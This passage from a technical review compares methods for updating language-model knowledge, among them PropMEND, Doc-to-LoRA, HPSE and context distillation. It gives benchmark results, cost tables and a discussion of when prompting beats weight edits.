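An older method, MEND, used paraphrases of the fact instead of these questions. When Liu and colleagues did the same, accuracy on consequences fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

On RippleEdits questions whose answers don't appear in the edited fact, PropMEND raised a small Llama model from 9.2% to 22.4%, exactly what the same model scored with the fact in its prompt. A second dataset shows how narrow the skill is. Each item links an invented person or company to real things, such as the country where someone was born, and the question asks for that country's currency. The scores are for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights:

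| Test items | Unedited | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities and relations from training | 8.0 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 34.7 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 17.7 | 51.9 |

With more training data and a hypernetwork of 3.4 billion weights, the first score rose to 98.5, but the last rose only to 17.8. PropMEND therefore seems to learn how to spread facts along the kinds of relation it was trained on, more than how to draw consequences in general. It adds about two seconds per edit, compared with 29 for fine-tuning the whole model. The study tested only single edits.

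Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, go from a document to a weight change without calculating a gradient at all. Their hypernetwork $H_\phi$ takes the states that a frozen model produces while processing the document $c$, and outputs a LoRA adapter. It learns by context distillation over many documents, where $x$ is a question about the document and $y$ an answer:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb E\ \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\ \big\|\ P_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

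After that training, adding a new document takes less than a second. On SQuAD, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) reached 82.5% of the score it gets when the passage is in the prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also used two reading tests that require calculating or reasoning from the passage, so some answers are conclusions that the text doesn't state. These tests don't measure whether the model gives up an old fact that the passage contradicts, which is the hard part of updating an article.

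Long documents go through the hypernetwork in chunks, and the adapters of the chunks add up:

$$W' = W + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} B^{(k)}A^{(k)}$$

Because the network processes each chunk separately, it can't resolve a pronoun in one chunk that refers to a name in another. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, this would rarely matter for a document like the Corven notice, but it could matter for a long report.

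Later work in 2026 addresses practical problems with such adapters. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes SHINE, which adds learned memory tokens to the document and generates the adapter from their hidden states. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of the hypernetwork across base models, so moving to a new model requires only thin new input and output layers. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that one adapter per document is unsustainable when new documents keep arriving. They merge the hypernetwork's internal vectors for several documents and decode the result into a single fixed-size adapter, which worked better than merging the finished adapters.

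The next table compares the main methods. "Unstated" refers to consequences that the new text doesn't contain.

| Method | Who derives the consequences | Cost of one update | Unstated consequences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | nobody in words; the teacher's probabilities carry them | five short texts and training on them | yes, simple ones |
| HPSE | nobody | five texts and 40 training steps | combinations of new facts |
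| Deductive Closure Training | the model itself | writing implications, then fine-tuning | yes |
| SEAL | the model itself, after reinforcement learning | writing implications, then fine-tuning | no |
| Synthetic documents | a separate writer model | 40,000 documents | yes, including distant ones |
| PropMEND | a hypernetwork trained on questions about them | about two seconds | yes |
| Doc-to-LoRA | a hypernetwork that imitates the teacher | under a second | some, in reading tests |

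### The case for leaving the document in the prompt

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher that has the document in its prompt, so an obvious alternative is to use the teacher directly. This usually gives better answers. Putting the definition in the prompt beat distillation on real Wikipedia sentences, putting the passage in the prompt beat Doc-to-LoRA, and PropMEND scored only a third as high as prompting when both entities and relations were new. HPSE's main results don't include a model with the passage in its prompt, so they don't show how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires. Prompting also takes little compute for short texts, and a stored document can still be used with a new model.

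Deductive Closure Training's lead over MeLLo shows that MeLLo's main weakness is retrieval. A question about the head of state of someone's country names neither the country nor its leader, so a retriever that compares the question with stored facts can easily miss the fact about the country's leader. Looking facts up by entity, as SKEME does, worked well on DocMEdit, but there the article's title supplied the entity.

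Prompt length is the other limit, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length and answers tend to get worse in long prompts. Charakorn and colleagues tested whether models could find a four-digit number hidden in filler text. Gemma 2 found it in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, the limit of its prompt. Doc-to-LoRA's accuracy stayed almost perfect up to 40,000 tokens, although it was trained on texts of at most 256. For a text of 128,000 tokens, answering from the prompt took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while the adapter took less than 50 megabytes. This saving favours weight changes when many people ask about the same long document. However, finding one number in filler is much easier than keeping track of many related facts.

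Large numbers of edits cause problems for both approaches, because a retriever has to pick out the right few and weight edits interfere with each other. Padmanabhan and colleagues jointly distilled 150 entity definitions into GPT-2 XL with little loss, while HPSE lost most of its single facts after 100 requests in a row. Joint training is probably safer when the updates can wait. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes both joint and sequential distillation, and recommends the sequential method for overwriting earlier updates. A second notice about Corven that named Berg's successor would need the sequential method.

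### Tests on whole documents

The published evaluations of HPSE, Deductive Closure Training, SEAL, PropMEND and Doc-to-LoRA mostly score answers to questions, and none includes revising an article. Liu and colleagues tried longer answers in a preliminary study and found that PropMEND tended to make the model's text worse. Slocum and colleagues also asked for longer outputs, including a web page with a recipe, but their judge checked only whether the output agreed with the implanted fact.

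HPSE comes closest, because two of its questions per passage call for everything in the passage. On these, it raised LoRA's score on Qwen2.5 from 64.1 to 73.3. The researchers call this joint recall, but the score is the share of the model's claims that the passage supports. It penalises invented claims but, at least as they describe it, does not penalise omissions.

HPSE may also work poorly for articles, because it trains the model to respond to "Introduce Corven Robotics" with only the contents of the notice. A good article would also mention the warehouse robots and the offices in Leeds, which the teacher's instructions exclude. MMLU, the study's only locality test, can't show whether the edited model leaves them out. A version for document-level updates could give the teacher the old article and the new facts, have it write the revised article, and train a student to produce that revision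 from the old article alone. The HPSE study did not test this.
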